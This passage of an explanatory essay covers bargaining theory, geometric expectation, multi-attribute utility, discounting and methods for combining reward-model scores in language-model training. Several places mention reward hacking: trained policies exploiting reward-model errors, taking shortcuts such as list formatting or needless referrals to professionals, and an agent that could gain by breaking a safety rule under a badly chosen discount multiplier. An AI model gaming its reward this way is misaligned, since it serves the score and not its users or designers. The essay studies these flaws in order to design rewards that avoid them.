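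Removing irrelevant alternatives can change Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution but not Nash's. Suppose two people can reach any pair of gains that sum to at most 10. Both solutions give them 5 each. If a new rule limits the second person's gain to 5, Nash's solution stays the same, since (5, 5) is still possible. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution changes because the largest possible gains are now 10 and 5. The first person must therefore gain twice as much as the second, so they gain about 6.67 and 3.33.

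It isn't obvious which answer is right. The second person has lost only options that nobody was going to choose, but those options may have supported their claim to half. A disagreement outcome makes a product of gains meaningful, but it doesn't oblige us to use one. The case for the product over its rivals rests mainly on independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Symmetry is also a substantial assumption. Without it, we could maximise a weighted product such as *g*₁^0.7 · *g*₂^0.3, where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gains. The theorem on weighted products left the same choice of weights open for scores on ratio scales.

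### When nobody knows what disagreement means

Sometimes there is no obvious disagreement outcome. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) gives the example of two roommates in the only available apartment in town, who are negotiating about cleaning, cooking and guests. If they fail to agree, they still have to live together, but the description of the problem doesn't specify how.

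Without a reference point, we are back with utilities on interval scales that have independent units and zeros. Vartiainen cites a proof by Conley and colleagues that no rule for choosing an outcome then satisfies the standard bargaining axioms. His alternative is to choose the solution *s* and the reference point *r* together. He adapts Nash's four axioms to pairs of outcomes and proves that they require us to maximise

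(*s*₁ − *r*₁)(*s*₂ − *r*₂)

over all available pairs in which *s* is at least as good as *r* for both people.

Both factors are differences in utility, so the choice of zero no longer matters, but the choice of which outcomes to include matters greatly. Suppose the available outcomes are (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and all lotteries among them. The largest product is 4, with (0, 0) as the reference point and (2, 2) as the solution. Now add the outcome (−4, 0), which is much worse than (0, 0) for the first person and no better for the second. The largest product becomes 16, with (−4, 0) as the reference point and (0, 4) as the solution. Adding an outcome that is bad for the first person has therefore reduced their utility at the solution from 2 to 0.

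We therefore still have to ask which outcomes are realistic when we apply Vartiainen's theorem. If the added outcome could really follow from a failure to agree, the first person is in a weak position and the shift makes some sense, but the shift is arbitrary if the outcome is on the list only because somebody thought of it.

### Geometric rationality

Nash's theorem covers two people who negotiate. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) uses the same product to combine the preferences of any number of people, whether or not they meet. The post is the first in his series on geometric rationality.

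The central idea of the series is the geometric expectation. If a quantity takes the value *f*ᵢ with probability *p*ᵢ, its geometric expectation is

G[*f*] = *f*₁^*p*₁ · *f*₂^*p*₂ · … · *fₙ*^*pₙ* = exp(Σ *p*ᵢ ln *f*ᵢ).

An even chance of 1 or 9 has an ordinary expectation of 5 and a geometric expectation of √(1 × 9) = 3. The values can't be negative, because the formula would then require the logarithm or square root of a negative number. If any value with a positive probability is 0, the geometric expectation is 0.

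The geometric expectation also needs a meaningful zero. If a gamble has an even chance of winning $1 or $100, the geometric expectation of the winnings is $10. But if the gambler already has $1,000, the geometric expectation of their total wealth after the gamble is √(1,001 × 1,100), or about $1,049.33, so the gamble adds about $49. We can at least argue that the right zero for money is having none, but utilities have no such natural zero.

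Garrabrant imagines choosing from behind a veil of ignorance, where you don't know which person you will be. You first calculate each person's expected utility as an ordinary average over what might happen in the world. You then take the geometric expectation over the people, weighting each person by the probability that you are them. With two equally likely people, this is the square root of the product of their expected utilities, so it ranks options the same way as Nash's product.

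Garrabrant suggests setting zero utility at some default world, chosen so that everyone can have non-negative utility at once. He doesn't say how to identify this world, though he remarks that a better understanding of boundaries between people might help.

Like the geometric mean of several scores, the geometric expectation doesn't need a common unit, but Garrabrant shows that it picks out a particular set of units. In his terms, utilitarians maximise the average of people's expected utilities, and egalitarians maximise the expected utility of whoever has the least. Both need a way to compare one person's unit with another's. He proves that some choice of units makes both recommend the same option, provided that lotteries are available and everyone can have a positive utility at once.

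X and Y illustrate the proof. The best lottery gave expected gains of 3.2 and 5.33. We change the units by dividing the first person's gains by 3.2 and the second's by 5.33, so that the lottery gives each of them an expected gain of 1.

| | First person | Second person | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.31 | 1.69 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Y | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Lottery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

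No option has an average utility above 1, so the lottery is a best choice for a utilitarian, tied with X and Y. It is the only best choice for an egalitarian. This works in general because, when someone's utility is close to 1, a small change in it changes its logarithm by almost the same amount. If some option had an average utility above 1, a small step from the lottery towards it would also raise the average logarithm. But the lottery already has the highest possible average logarithm, so no such option exists.

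The result is unique if we require everyone to end up with the same utility, but several results may be possible if we only maximise the lowest utility. Garrabrant originally claimed more about uniqueness in the post than the proof supported, and corrected the claim after Caspar Oesterheld asked about it in a comment.

### Moving the default and changing the unit

Critics of the geometric approach point out that its recommendations depend on which outcome is assigned zero utility for each person. Suppose two people are dividing 100 units of a resource, and each person's utility rises linearly with their share. If zero is set at a default where both get nothing, the product is largest when each gets 50. If the default instead gives the second person 40 units and the first none, we maximise (100 − *x*)(*x* − 40), where *x* is the second person's share, and the second person gets 70.

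In a negotiation, we should expect someone with a good fallback to get more, since they can hold out for it. Behind a veil of ignorance, nobody is negotiating, so the fallback has to come from a moral judgement about what people are entitled to. Whoever makes that judgement strongly influences the result.

The approach better handles super-beneficiaries, also called utility monsters, whose utilities are so extreme that they dominate everyone else's. Garrabrant gives two examples. Cookie Monster gets a "bazillion" utility from every cookie, so a utilitarian gives him almost everything. Oscar the Grouch can never get more than a bazillionth of a unit of utility, so an egalitarian devotes almost everything to him. Neither exaggeration changes which split maximizes the product. If the second person in the example got 1,000 times as much utility from each unit, with a default of nothing, the best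 split would still be 50 each.

This is only an advantage if the factor of 1,000 is an artefact of the scale. Someone who really benefits 1,000 times as much from a medicine seems to have a stronger claim to it, and taking the product removes that difference too. In the comments on Garrabrant's post, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that many utilitarians want to maximise welfare rather than preference satisfaction. If we could measure welfare on a common scale, we would have no reason to discard the unit. Oesterheld replied that utility functions have a fairly solid foundation in rational preferences and that, as far as he knew, numerical welfare has none. Garrabrant agreed that his argument was about preferences. In the post, he also wrote that we might want to use the product for fairness even if we could compare people's utilities.

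### Independence and Harsanyi's theorem

The geometric approach also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. The product ranks Y above X. By independence, replacing some of the chance of Y with a chance of X should make things worse, so Y should also rank above any lottery between the two. But we saw that a lottery with a 4/15 chance of X has a product of 17.07, compared with 16 for Y.

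Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing a city to live in, and their utilities, measured from some default, are (4, 2) for Atlanta and (2, 5) for Boston. The products are 8 and 10, so they choose Boston. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which has utilities of (2, 10), and that they will move there if he does. They need a backup in case he doesn't. Atlanta gives the whole plan expected utilities of (2.4, 8.4), with a product of 20.16, while Boston gives (2, 9), with a product of 18. They therefore choose Atlanta as the backup, because Bob already gains a lot from the likely move to California.

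The usual objection is that someone could exploit the couple. Once the job has fallen through, only Atlanta and Boston are left, and they prefer Boston. A trader could charge them a small fee to switch, although they could have planned on Boston for free. Defenders of the geometric approach reply that the couple should refuse the trade and stick to the plan, since it was fair to both of them when they made it. This protects them from the trader, but their choice between the two cities then depends on a job Bob can no longer get, and only Bob is worse off as a result.

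In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that this conflict is general. Suppose the preferences of each person and of the group satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

The group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, so its utility for a lottery can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. The group also satisfies the axioms, so its utility for an even chance of two options must be halfway between its utilities for those options. A weighted sum has this property, but a product doesn't. For example, an even chance of X and Y gives expected gains of (2.5, 6.5), with a product of 16.25, while the average of the products for X and Y is 12.5.

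One response to the theorem is that a rule based on a product is a procedure for settling disagreements, so we shouldn't call its results preferences. On this view, the couple isn't irrational, because a couple isn't an agent. Alice and Bob may have good reasons to use the procedure, but these give no reason to doubt the axioms for individuals.

Defenders of the product instead regard the theorem as evidence that a group which satisfies the axioms can't represent a voluntary agreement. Suppose two people are dividing $100 and their utilities are proportional to the money. If we maximise a weighted sum, the person with the larger weight gets everything. If the weights are equal, every split is equally good. No weights make a 50–50 split better than the alternatives, so there may be no weights that both people would accept. Maximising a weighted product splits the money in proportion to the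 exponents, so with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, one person gets $70 and the other gets $30.

Later proofs on geometric utilitarianism, which combines people's utilities using a weighted product, show that this holds generally. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. For any efficient outcome that gives everyone a positive utility, there are exponents that make it the best outcome by weighted product, and no outcome with different utilities ties with it. There are also weights that make it a best outcome by weighted sum, but other outcomes may tie with it, as with the $100. When all the exponents are positive, changing them slightly changes people's utilities only slightly, whereas a slight change in the weights of a sum can move all the money from one person to the other.

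These results show that weighted products are a flexible way to describe compromises, but not that any particular product is right. If suitable exponents exist for every efficient outcome, including very unfair ones, the moral judgment lies entirely in the choice of exponents. The proofs also take the utilities' zero points as given.

### When one person cares about several things

So far, each factor has belonged to a different person. A single person may also care about several attributes of an outcome, such as the helpfulness and safety of an answer. A product of attributes can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because the product is itself the person's utility. We evaluate a lottery by multiplying the attributes within each outcome and then averaging the products. Nash and Garrabrant's rules violate independence because they average each person's utility before multiplying.

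Adding up pros and cons is the more familiar way to combine attributes. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains when this is legitimate, with the example of someone looking for a flat. Suppose they prefer a central flat of 50 m² to a beach flat of 40 m² when both cost £500 a month, but prefer the beach flat when both cost £400. Adding separate scores for size, location and cost can't represent these preferences, because a shared cost would add the same amount to both totals. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that with at least three attributes, and some technical conditions, an additive score exists exactly when preferences between two options never depend on the attributes they share.

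We can't always tell from choices without risk whether someone's utility is a product or a sum. One of the book's exercises concerns someone whose utility is their wealth multiplied by their height. If both are positive, the logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms, so an additive score ranks every combination in the same order. The two scores can disagree only when there is risk. An even chance of (1, 1) or (4, 4) has an average product of 8.5, while getting (2, 2) for certain has a product of 4, so the gamble is better. If utility is instead the sum of the logarithms, the two options are equally good. Multiplying utilities instead of adding them is therefore partly a claim about which risks are worth taking.

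In their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions under which a person's overall utility includes a product of the utilities of separate attributes. The main condition is mutual utility independence, which requires that a person's preferences among gambles on either attribute don't depend on the level at which the other is fixed. Suppose a designer considers a moderately helpful answer exactly as good as an even chance of a very helpful answer or a useless one when all the answers are perfectly safe. To meet the condition, the designer must also consider them equally good when all the answers are slightly unsafe, and the same must hold with helpfulness and safety swapped.

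Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the separate utilities of the two attributes, each scaled from 0 at the attribute's worst level to 1 at its best. Let *U* be the utility of the combination, scaled from 0 when both attributes are at their worst to 1 when both are at their best. Let *k*₁ be the value of *U* when the first attribute is at its best and the second is at its worst, and let *k*₂ be the value in the reverse case.

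If we fix the second attribute at any level, mutual utility independence tells us that *U* and *u*₁ represent the same preferences among gambles on the first. By the uniqueness of utility, *U* must then be a positive affine transformation of *u*₁, so it rises in a straight line as *u*₁ goes from 0 to 1. We only need to know where the line starts and ends. By the same argument for the second attribute, the starting point rises from 0 to *k*₂ as *u*₂ goes from 0 to 1, so it is *k*₂*u*₂. The end point rises from *k*₁ to 1, so it is *k*₁ + (1 − *k*₁)*u*₂. Joining the two points gives

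*U* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + (1 − *k*₁ − *k*₂)*u*₁*u*₂.

Keeney and Raiffa write the last coefficient as *K* · *k*₁*k*₂. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 0.4, then *K* is 1.25 and the formula becomes

*U* = 0.4*u*₁ + 0.4*u*₂ + 0.2*u*₁*u*₂.

We find the constants by asking the person about gambles. For *k*₁, we offer a choice between a certain outcome, with the first attribute at its best and the second at its worst, and a gamble that gives the best of both with probability *p* and the worst of both otherwise. The value of *p* that makes the person indifferent between the two is *k*₁, because the gamble's expected utility is *p*. A similar question gives *k*₂.

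An analyst can check the answers by asking the person to choose between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of both attributes at their best or both at their worst. The second gives an even chance of the first attribute at its best and the second at its worst, or the reverse. The first gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, and the second has (*k*₁ + *k*₂)/2, which is 0.4 in the example. Someone with these constants should prefer the first gamble, because each attribute is worth more when the other is good. If they are indifferent, *k*₁ and *k*₂ must sum to 1, and the product term disappears. If they prefer the second gamble, the product term has a negative coefficient.

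### Where the zeros of a product come from

The separate terms for *u*₁ and *u*₂ protect the formula from an arbitrary choice of zero. Suppose we add 1 to the first attribute's utility, so that *v* = *u*₁ + 1. Substituting *v* − 1 for *u*₁ gives

*U* = 0.4*v* + 0.2*u*₂ + 0.2*vu*₂ − 0.4.

The coefficient of *u*₂ has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2 to offset the larger values in the product, and every outcome keeps the same utility. Asking the same questions about gambles with the new numbers would give these coefficients. Changing the zero but keeping the old coefficients would be a mistake, like converting weights to grams and leaving densities in kilograms per litre.

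We can also rewrite the formula as a single product. Multiplying out shows that

1 + *KU* = (1 + *Kk*₁*u*₁)(1 + *Kk*₂*u*₂),

which in the example is 1 + 1.25*U* = (1 + 0.5*u*₁)(1 + 0.5*u*₂). Ranking outcomes or gambles by *U* is therefore the same as ranking them by the expected value of (*u*₁ + 2)(*u*₂ + 2). So these preferences do have the form of a pure product, but the zero of each factor lies 2 units below the worst level of the attribute. A designer who set the zero at the worst level, because the scoring form started there, would have chosen the wrong product.

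This can change which answer is best. Under the pure product *u*₁*u*₂, the earlier answer with 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety narrowly beats the one with 0.3 and 0.9. If we treat those scores as attribute utilities, the formula with constants of 0.4 gives the first answer 0.50 and the second 0.534, so the second wins.

The pure product *u*₁*u*₂ is the case where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 0. It requires a strong assumption, that when either attribute is at its worst, the level of the other makes no difference. The table compares the pure product with the alternatives.

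| Helpfulness, safety | Sum with equal weights | *k*₁ = *k*₂ = 0.4 | Pure product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst, worst | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best, worst | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Worst, best | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Best, best | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A designer may want the claim to hold for safety, so that an answer that severely violates the content policy gets no credit for being helpful. But the pure product also gives a useless answer 0 whether it is perfectly safe or dangerous, and most designers would presumably want the safe one to score higher. They could, for example, keep *k*₁ at 0 and set *k*₂ to 0.5. The utility is then *u*₂(0.5 + 0.5*u*₁), which is still a product but with the zero of the helpfulness factor moved. A perfectly safe but useless answer now gets 0.5, and every answer at the worst level of safety still gets 0.

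If mutual utility independence fails, no choice of constants makes the formula correct. It fails, for example, if a designer accepts risks with helpfulness when the stakes are low but avoids them when an answer could be dangerous. Strictly speaking, even the pure product violates the condition when one attribute is at its worst level, because the person is then indifferent among all gambles on the other.

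### Multiplying the value of the future

The same reasoning applies to events that follow each other in time. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds one axiom, memorylessness, to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It requires that someone's preferences among possible futures from a given state don't depend on how they reached that state.

Consider a single step *t* followed by some future τ. By memorylessness, putting the same step in front of every future doesn't change the person's preferences among lotteries over them. The utility of the whole sequence must therefore be a positive affine transformation of the utility of the future alone:

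*u*(*t* followed by τ) = *r*(*t*) + *m*(*t*) · *u*(τ), with *m*(*t*) > 0.

Each step thus has a reward *r* and a multiplier *m*, which acts as a discount factor that can vary from step to step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh set the utility of an empty future, in which nothing more happens, to 0. The rewards are then unique except for their unit, and the multipliers are fixed except at steps after which nothing that happens makes a difference. The product *m* · *u* is therefore meaningful, since *m* lies on an absolute scale and *u* on a ratio scale. If we instead give the empty future a utility of *b*, we can keep the preferences the same by adding *b*(1 − *m*(*t*)) to each step's reward. This separate term offsets the change of zero, as in Keeney and Raiffa's formula.

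The ordinary undiscounted return is the special case where every multiplier is 1. It requires a stronger axiom, additivity, which rules out some preferences that seem reasonable. Suppose two routes lead to the same place. The scenic route has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5, and the direct route has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. If the journey ends there, the scenic route is better. If it continues with something worth 4, the direct route is better, because it gives 1 + 4 = 5 and the scenic route gives 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. Under additivity, whichever route is better by itself must stay better whatever comes next.

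*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) derived a similar formula earlier from a longer list of axioms. The axioms describe a person who ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy, and who must not change their mind about what to do later merely because they have taken the action they planned. The resulting multiplier Γ depends on the state and the action, and it can exceed 1 at some steps, provided that the distant future still counts for less and less.

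Pitis illustrates the need for a varying multiplier with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down to a lower one but can't climb back up. Walking forever on the low, middle and high paths has utilities of 100, 0 and 50, and routes with jumps have their own utilities. With one state for each path, no reward function with a fixed discount factor fits all of these utilities. If the discount factor is 0.9 and we fit the rewards to the high path and the routes with jumps, the low path gets −30 and the middle path gets −20, which reverses their order.

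A fixed discount factor may still be good enough for some uses. Pitis proves that if preferences satisfy his axioms and have an optimal policy, then for any fixed discount factor below 1, there is a reward function that makes the same policy optimal and gives it the correct utility. But the order of the other policies may be wrong, as in the cliff example, and this matters if training stops early.

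Earlier economists had argued that the multiplier can never exceed 1, because repeating a step that multiplied the value of the future by more than 1 would make the utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that such a sequence may be impossible, just as a chess player can't make the same opening move again and again, and that we shouldn't require preferences about impossible sequences.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) connects these results. It studies preferences over histories of observations and actions, and uses an axiom about how much a delay reduces the importance of what follows. If the discount can vary from step to step and take any non-negative value, this axiom is equivalent to memorylessness, given the paper's other axioms. If the discount must always be 1, the axiom is equivalent to additivity.

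These theorems justify multiplying the utility of the future by a number that depends on the present step, but not multiplying two rewards that the agent gets at the same step. A designer could use the multiplier to make later successes count for less after a safety violation, for example by setting *m* to 0.1 for that step. The violation would then reduce the value of a future worth 10 to 1, but it would also raise the value of a future worth −10 to −1, so an agent facing the bad future would gain 9 by breaking the rule. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the reward for the violating step low enough to cancel the largest possible gain, or ensure that no future is worse than stopping.

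## Can reward model scores be turned into probabilities and multiplied?

The scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model have an arbitrary zero for each prompt, so ranking answers by the product of two raw scores is meaningless. Probabilities have a fixed zero and unit. If we could convert each score into the probability that an answer is good, we could multiply the probabilities without this problem. Wang and colleagues proposed such a conversion, called the log-sigmoid-centred transformation.

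### From scores to a product

The derivation starts from the policy that we want. Suppose each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has some probability of being judged good, and we want a model that samples from the base model's good answers. By Bayes' rule, that model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) · *P*(good | *x*, *y*).

Training on a reward *u* with a drift penalty of strength β leads to a policy proportional to π₀(*y*) exp(*u*(*y*)/β). If β is 1, the two policies are the same when

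*u*(*x*, *y*) = log *P*(good | *x*, *y*).

For other values of β, this reward gives the probability of being good an exponent of 1/β, so a smaller β favours good answers more strongly.

If annotators had labelled single answers as good or bad, a reward model could learn *P*(good) directly. Comparisons only show which of two answers people prefer. Wang and colleagues therefore choose a reference answer for each prompt and call *y* good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that as

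*P*(good | *x*, *y*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*_ref(*x*)),

where *r*_ref(*x*) is the reference answer's score. If we add an unknown constant *C*(*x*) to every score for the prompt, both terms rise by the same amount and the probability doesn't change. Take the two cooking answers whose scores could equally well be 2 and 0 or 12 and 10. A reference halfway between them scores 1 in the first version and 11 in the second, and in both versions the answers get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Without a reference, σ would give 0.88 and 0.50 in the first version and almost exactly 1 for both answers in the second.

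With several properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each property has its own reward model and reference. We want the probability that an answer is good on all of them, which the separate probabilities don't determine. Wang and colleagues assume that the judgements are independent given the prompt and the answer. Helpful answers may still tend to be more harmful in general. The assumption is only that, for one particular answer, a judgement on one property carries no information about the judgement on another. The probabilities then multiply, and their logarithms add:

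*u*(*x*, *y*) = Σ log σ(*rᵢ*(*x*, *y*) − *r*_ref,ᵢ(*x*)).

In the paper's example, one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each property, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores, measured from the references, sum to about 4.39 for each answer, so training on that sum doesn't favour either. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.446, so with β = 1, training on the transformed scores multiplies the odds of the first answer against the second by about 1.8.

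The difference comes from the slope of log σ, which is 1 − *P*(good). When an answer already has a 0.99 chance of being good on a property, an extra point on that property adds about 0.01 to the reward, compared with about 0.5 when the chance is 0.45. When the raw score is far below the reference, the transformed score rises almost one for one with it.

### The experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness

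Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. In each dataset, annotators compared two replies to the same conversation on one of these properties. The researchers used half of each training set to fit a reward model based on T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on the preferred helpful replies, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a range of penalty strengths.

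The two properties had different references. For harmlessness, the reference was a variation on "I can't answer that". Such a reply would be very easy to beat on helpfulness, so the reference there was the estimated 85th percentile score, based on 64 answers per prompt sampled from the fine-tuned model.

When training targeted one property at a time, the transformed scores gave higher win rates than the raw scores at every distance from the starting model. This held whether the evaluator was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data or a PaLM 2 model prompted to pick the better reply. The transformed scores also led to fewer shortcuts, such as formatting every answer as a list or telling users to consult a professional.

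For both properties together, Wang and colleagues compared the transformed scores with the best weighted sum of raw scores. They counted an answer as a success if the larger T5 model scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed scores did better again, both in reinforcement learning and when the researchers sampled up to 191 answers and kept the one with the highest combined reward. Even policies that had moved little from the starting model improved. The researchers attribute that gain mainly to the product, since such policies have had little chance to exploit errors in the reward models.

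This is decent evidence, but it has two weaknesses. The measure of success requires an answer to be good on both properties, which is what the product was designed to reward. The T5 evaluator was also trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may share some of their mistakes.

One of the paper's ablations concerns the arbitrary zero. Subtracting the reference without applying log σ made no difference, as expected, because adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. Applying log σ to the raw scores, with a reference of 0 for every prompt, did worse than no transformation.

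### What later work found

The transformation did less well in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). Fu, Zhao and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on a single reward, and had another language model compare its answers with those from before the training. The table shows the win rates on one benchmark, adjusted for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
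|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid-centred score | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward (their own method) | 70.8% |

The transformation prevented the collapse seen with raw scores but left the model slightly worse than before training. Fu and colleagues' own method also uses σ(*r* − *r*_ref), but without the logarithm, and averages it over several reference answers. These were ordinary answers from the starting model, while the log-sigmoid version used an estimated 85th percentile as its reference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the logarithm. Fu and colleagues also used a penalty coefficient of 0.005, smaller than any that Wang and colleagues list for their transformed rewards. The experiment had only one reward, so it didn't test multiplying.

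Taking the logarithm is optional, and it changes the optimal policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) also analyses training in which the reward is *P* itself, the probability that an answer is acceptable. The optimal policy is then proportional to π₀ exp(*P*/β) instead of π₀*P*^(1/β). With β = 1, this reward favours an answer with a 0.9 chance of being acceptable over one with a 0.001 chance by a factor of only about 2.5, whereas the logarithm favours it by a factor of 900.

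Both versions rank single answers in the same order, but they can rank policies differently. Suppose half of one policy's answers have a 0.99 chance of being good and the other half have a 0.01 chance, while every answer from a second policy has a 0.4 chance. The first policy produces good answers more often (50% of the time, compared with 40%), but the second has the higher average log probability because the logarithm of 0.01 is a large negative number.

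*CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the transformation to combine three reward models and measured how often the result agreed with human preferences. It agreed 56.6% of the time on one dataset and 59.5% on another, barely ahead of a plain average (56.5% and 58.9%). The best of the three models, used alone, did better than either combination, with 60.4% and 60.2%.

Zhang and colleagues tested a modified version of the method Wang and colleagues derived. They used a single reference for each reward model, the median score over all the training answers, so the unknown shift for each prompt remained. They also divided each model's scores by their standard deviation, which changes the unit, so σ no longer gave the Bradley-Terry probability. Their goal was to predict people's overall preference, and people may prefer an answer that doesn't score well on every reward model.

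A related method also improved on a plain sum. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, made the harmlessness reward steeper below a threshold and flatter above it, then added it to the unchanged helpfulness reward. Another language model judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained on the plain sum in 75% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and more helpful in 52%. But the best threshold in their grid search was a raw score of 0 for every prompt, the kind of constant reference that had hurt performance in Wang and colleagues' ablation. A raw score of 0 has no meaning in the comparisons used to train a reward model. The threshold may have worked because this model's raw scores happened to be at similar enough levels across prompts, but a developer couldn't count on that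 with another reward model.

### The choice of reference

The transformation removes the arbitrary zero but requires a reference, and the choice of reference can change the ranking. Suppose one answer scores (2, 2) on two properties and another scores (0, 5). The table shows the product of each answer's probabilities when the reference has the same score on both properties.

| Reference score | Answer (2, 2) | Answer (0, 5) |
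|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.776 | 0.497 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.114 |
| 5 | 0.0022 | 0.0033 |

The order reverses when the reference score passes about 4.15. When the scores are far below the reference, log σ is nearly linear, so the product ranks answers in nearly the same order as the sum of their scores, which is 4 for the first answer and 5 for the second. When the reference is low, the ranking depends mainly on each answer's lower score.

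A reference at the 85th percentile is better than 85% of the starting model's answers. For the weaker of these answers, the method behaves much like the sum it was meant to improve on.

Moving only one reference changes the balance between the properties. With both references at 0, answers of (1, 3) and (3, 1) tie. If we raise the first reference to 2, the products become 0.26 and 0.53, so the second answer scores higher. If we raise the second reference instead, the first answer scores higher. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that references act like weights. In the experiment with many sampled answers, equal weights had worked best for the raw scores, so they set both references at the starting model's median. In reinforcement learning, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness had worked best, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile.

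Still, a reference is easier to defend than an arbitrary zero. Like the disagreement outcome in bargaining, it has a stated meaning that people can discuss. A designer can show someone the refusal "I can't answer that" and ask whether every answer less harmful than this should count as harmless. The 75th percentile is harder to justify, particularly if the designer picked it because the results looked better.

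### When judgements aren't independent

Wang and colleagues state the independence assumption but don't test it. Each comparison in their data covers only one property, so the data don't show how often the same person would approve of an answer on both properties.

The assumption can fail simply because annotators differ. Suppose half are strict and half are lenient, and each judges the two properties independently.

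| | Answer P | Answer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Strict annotators' approval on each property | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Lenient annotators' approval on each property | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 1.0 |
| Average approval on each property | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.95 |
| Product of the averages | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Chance that one annotator approves on both | 0.45 | 0.395 |

Q ranks first by the product, although a randomly chosen annotator is more likely to approve of P on both properties. The product gives the probability that two annotators, chosen separately and each judging one property, would both approve. If a single user has to be satisfied on both properties, the last row is the relevant one.

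Some rankings, including the one in Wang and colleagues' example, hold whether or not the events are independent. Two events with probabilities of 0.9 each must happen together at least 80% of the time, while events with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99 can happen together at most 45% of the time.

Judges may also let their opinion of one property affect their opinion of another, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested for this effect in language models that score essays on several traits. After subtracting the scores predicted by a statistical model, the average correlation between traits was still 0.264, and it varied from 0.15 to 0.49 between judges. Such correlations depend heavily on the statistical model. For the same human raters, they were between 0 and 0.26 in one analysis and between 0.36 and 0.59 in another. The study gives some reason to doubt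 that judgments of different properties are independent, but we can't infer from it how far off a product of preference probabilities would be.

A common precaution is to have the judge consider one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main experiments. This may reduce halo effects, but it wouldn't remove the dependence in the table, where every annotator already judges the properties separately.

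### When the probabilities are wrong

The probabilities being multiplied must also be calibrated, meaning that they match the true frequencies of people's preferences (*RewardUQ*, 2026). Researchers check this by grouping predictions with similar probabilities and comparing each group's average with how often people made the predicted choice. Subtracting a reference doesn't ensure calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an additional calibration step wherever a system uses reward scores to measure confidence, for example to block unsafe answers.

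Suppose two answers have scores of (1, 1) and (0, 3), measured from the references. After applying σ to each score, the products are 0.53 and 0.48, so the first answer ranks higher. If the first reward model is overconfident and its gaps are twice as wide as people's choices justify, the correct scores are (0.5, 1) and (0, 3). The products are then 0.46 and 0.48, and the second answer ranks higher. The unit of each score has to be right because σ is applied before multiplying. If positive scores were multiplied directly, changing a unit would never affect the ranking.

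More data won't always fix the problem. In the earlier example, annotators prefer A to B and B to C with odds of 3 to 1, but A to C with odds of only 5 to 1. If they compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores imply odds of about 6.5 to 1 for A against C, so with C as the reference, A gets a probability of 0.87 instead of the true 0.83. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) discusses a related problem in models that predict the outcomes of actions. When preferences depend on circumstances that the model can't observe, the scores reflect how often an outcome wins comparisons, which may differ from how often it occurs.

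In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the predicted probability of beating a reference answer followed an outside judge's win rate up to about 0.8. Above that, the relationship weakened. This weaker relationship matters less for the transformed reward than for raw scores, since the logarithm is fairly flat near 1. But a small β magnifies any error. The penalties Wang and colleagues used for the two properties together correspond to 1/β between about 9 and 70. If a reward model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 when the correct value is 0.85, the answer's weight in the optimal policy is too large by a factor of about 1.7 when 1/β is 9 and more than 50 when it is 70.

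Scores between 0 and 1 aren't always probabilities, either. Yuan and colleagues describe the safety score used to train GPT-5 as a measure of how closely an answer follows the content policy. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of all judges would call the answer safe, so the argument from independent judgements can't justify multiplying the safety score by a helpfulness score.

### Adding raw scores instead

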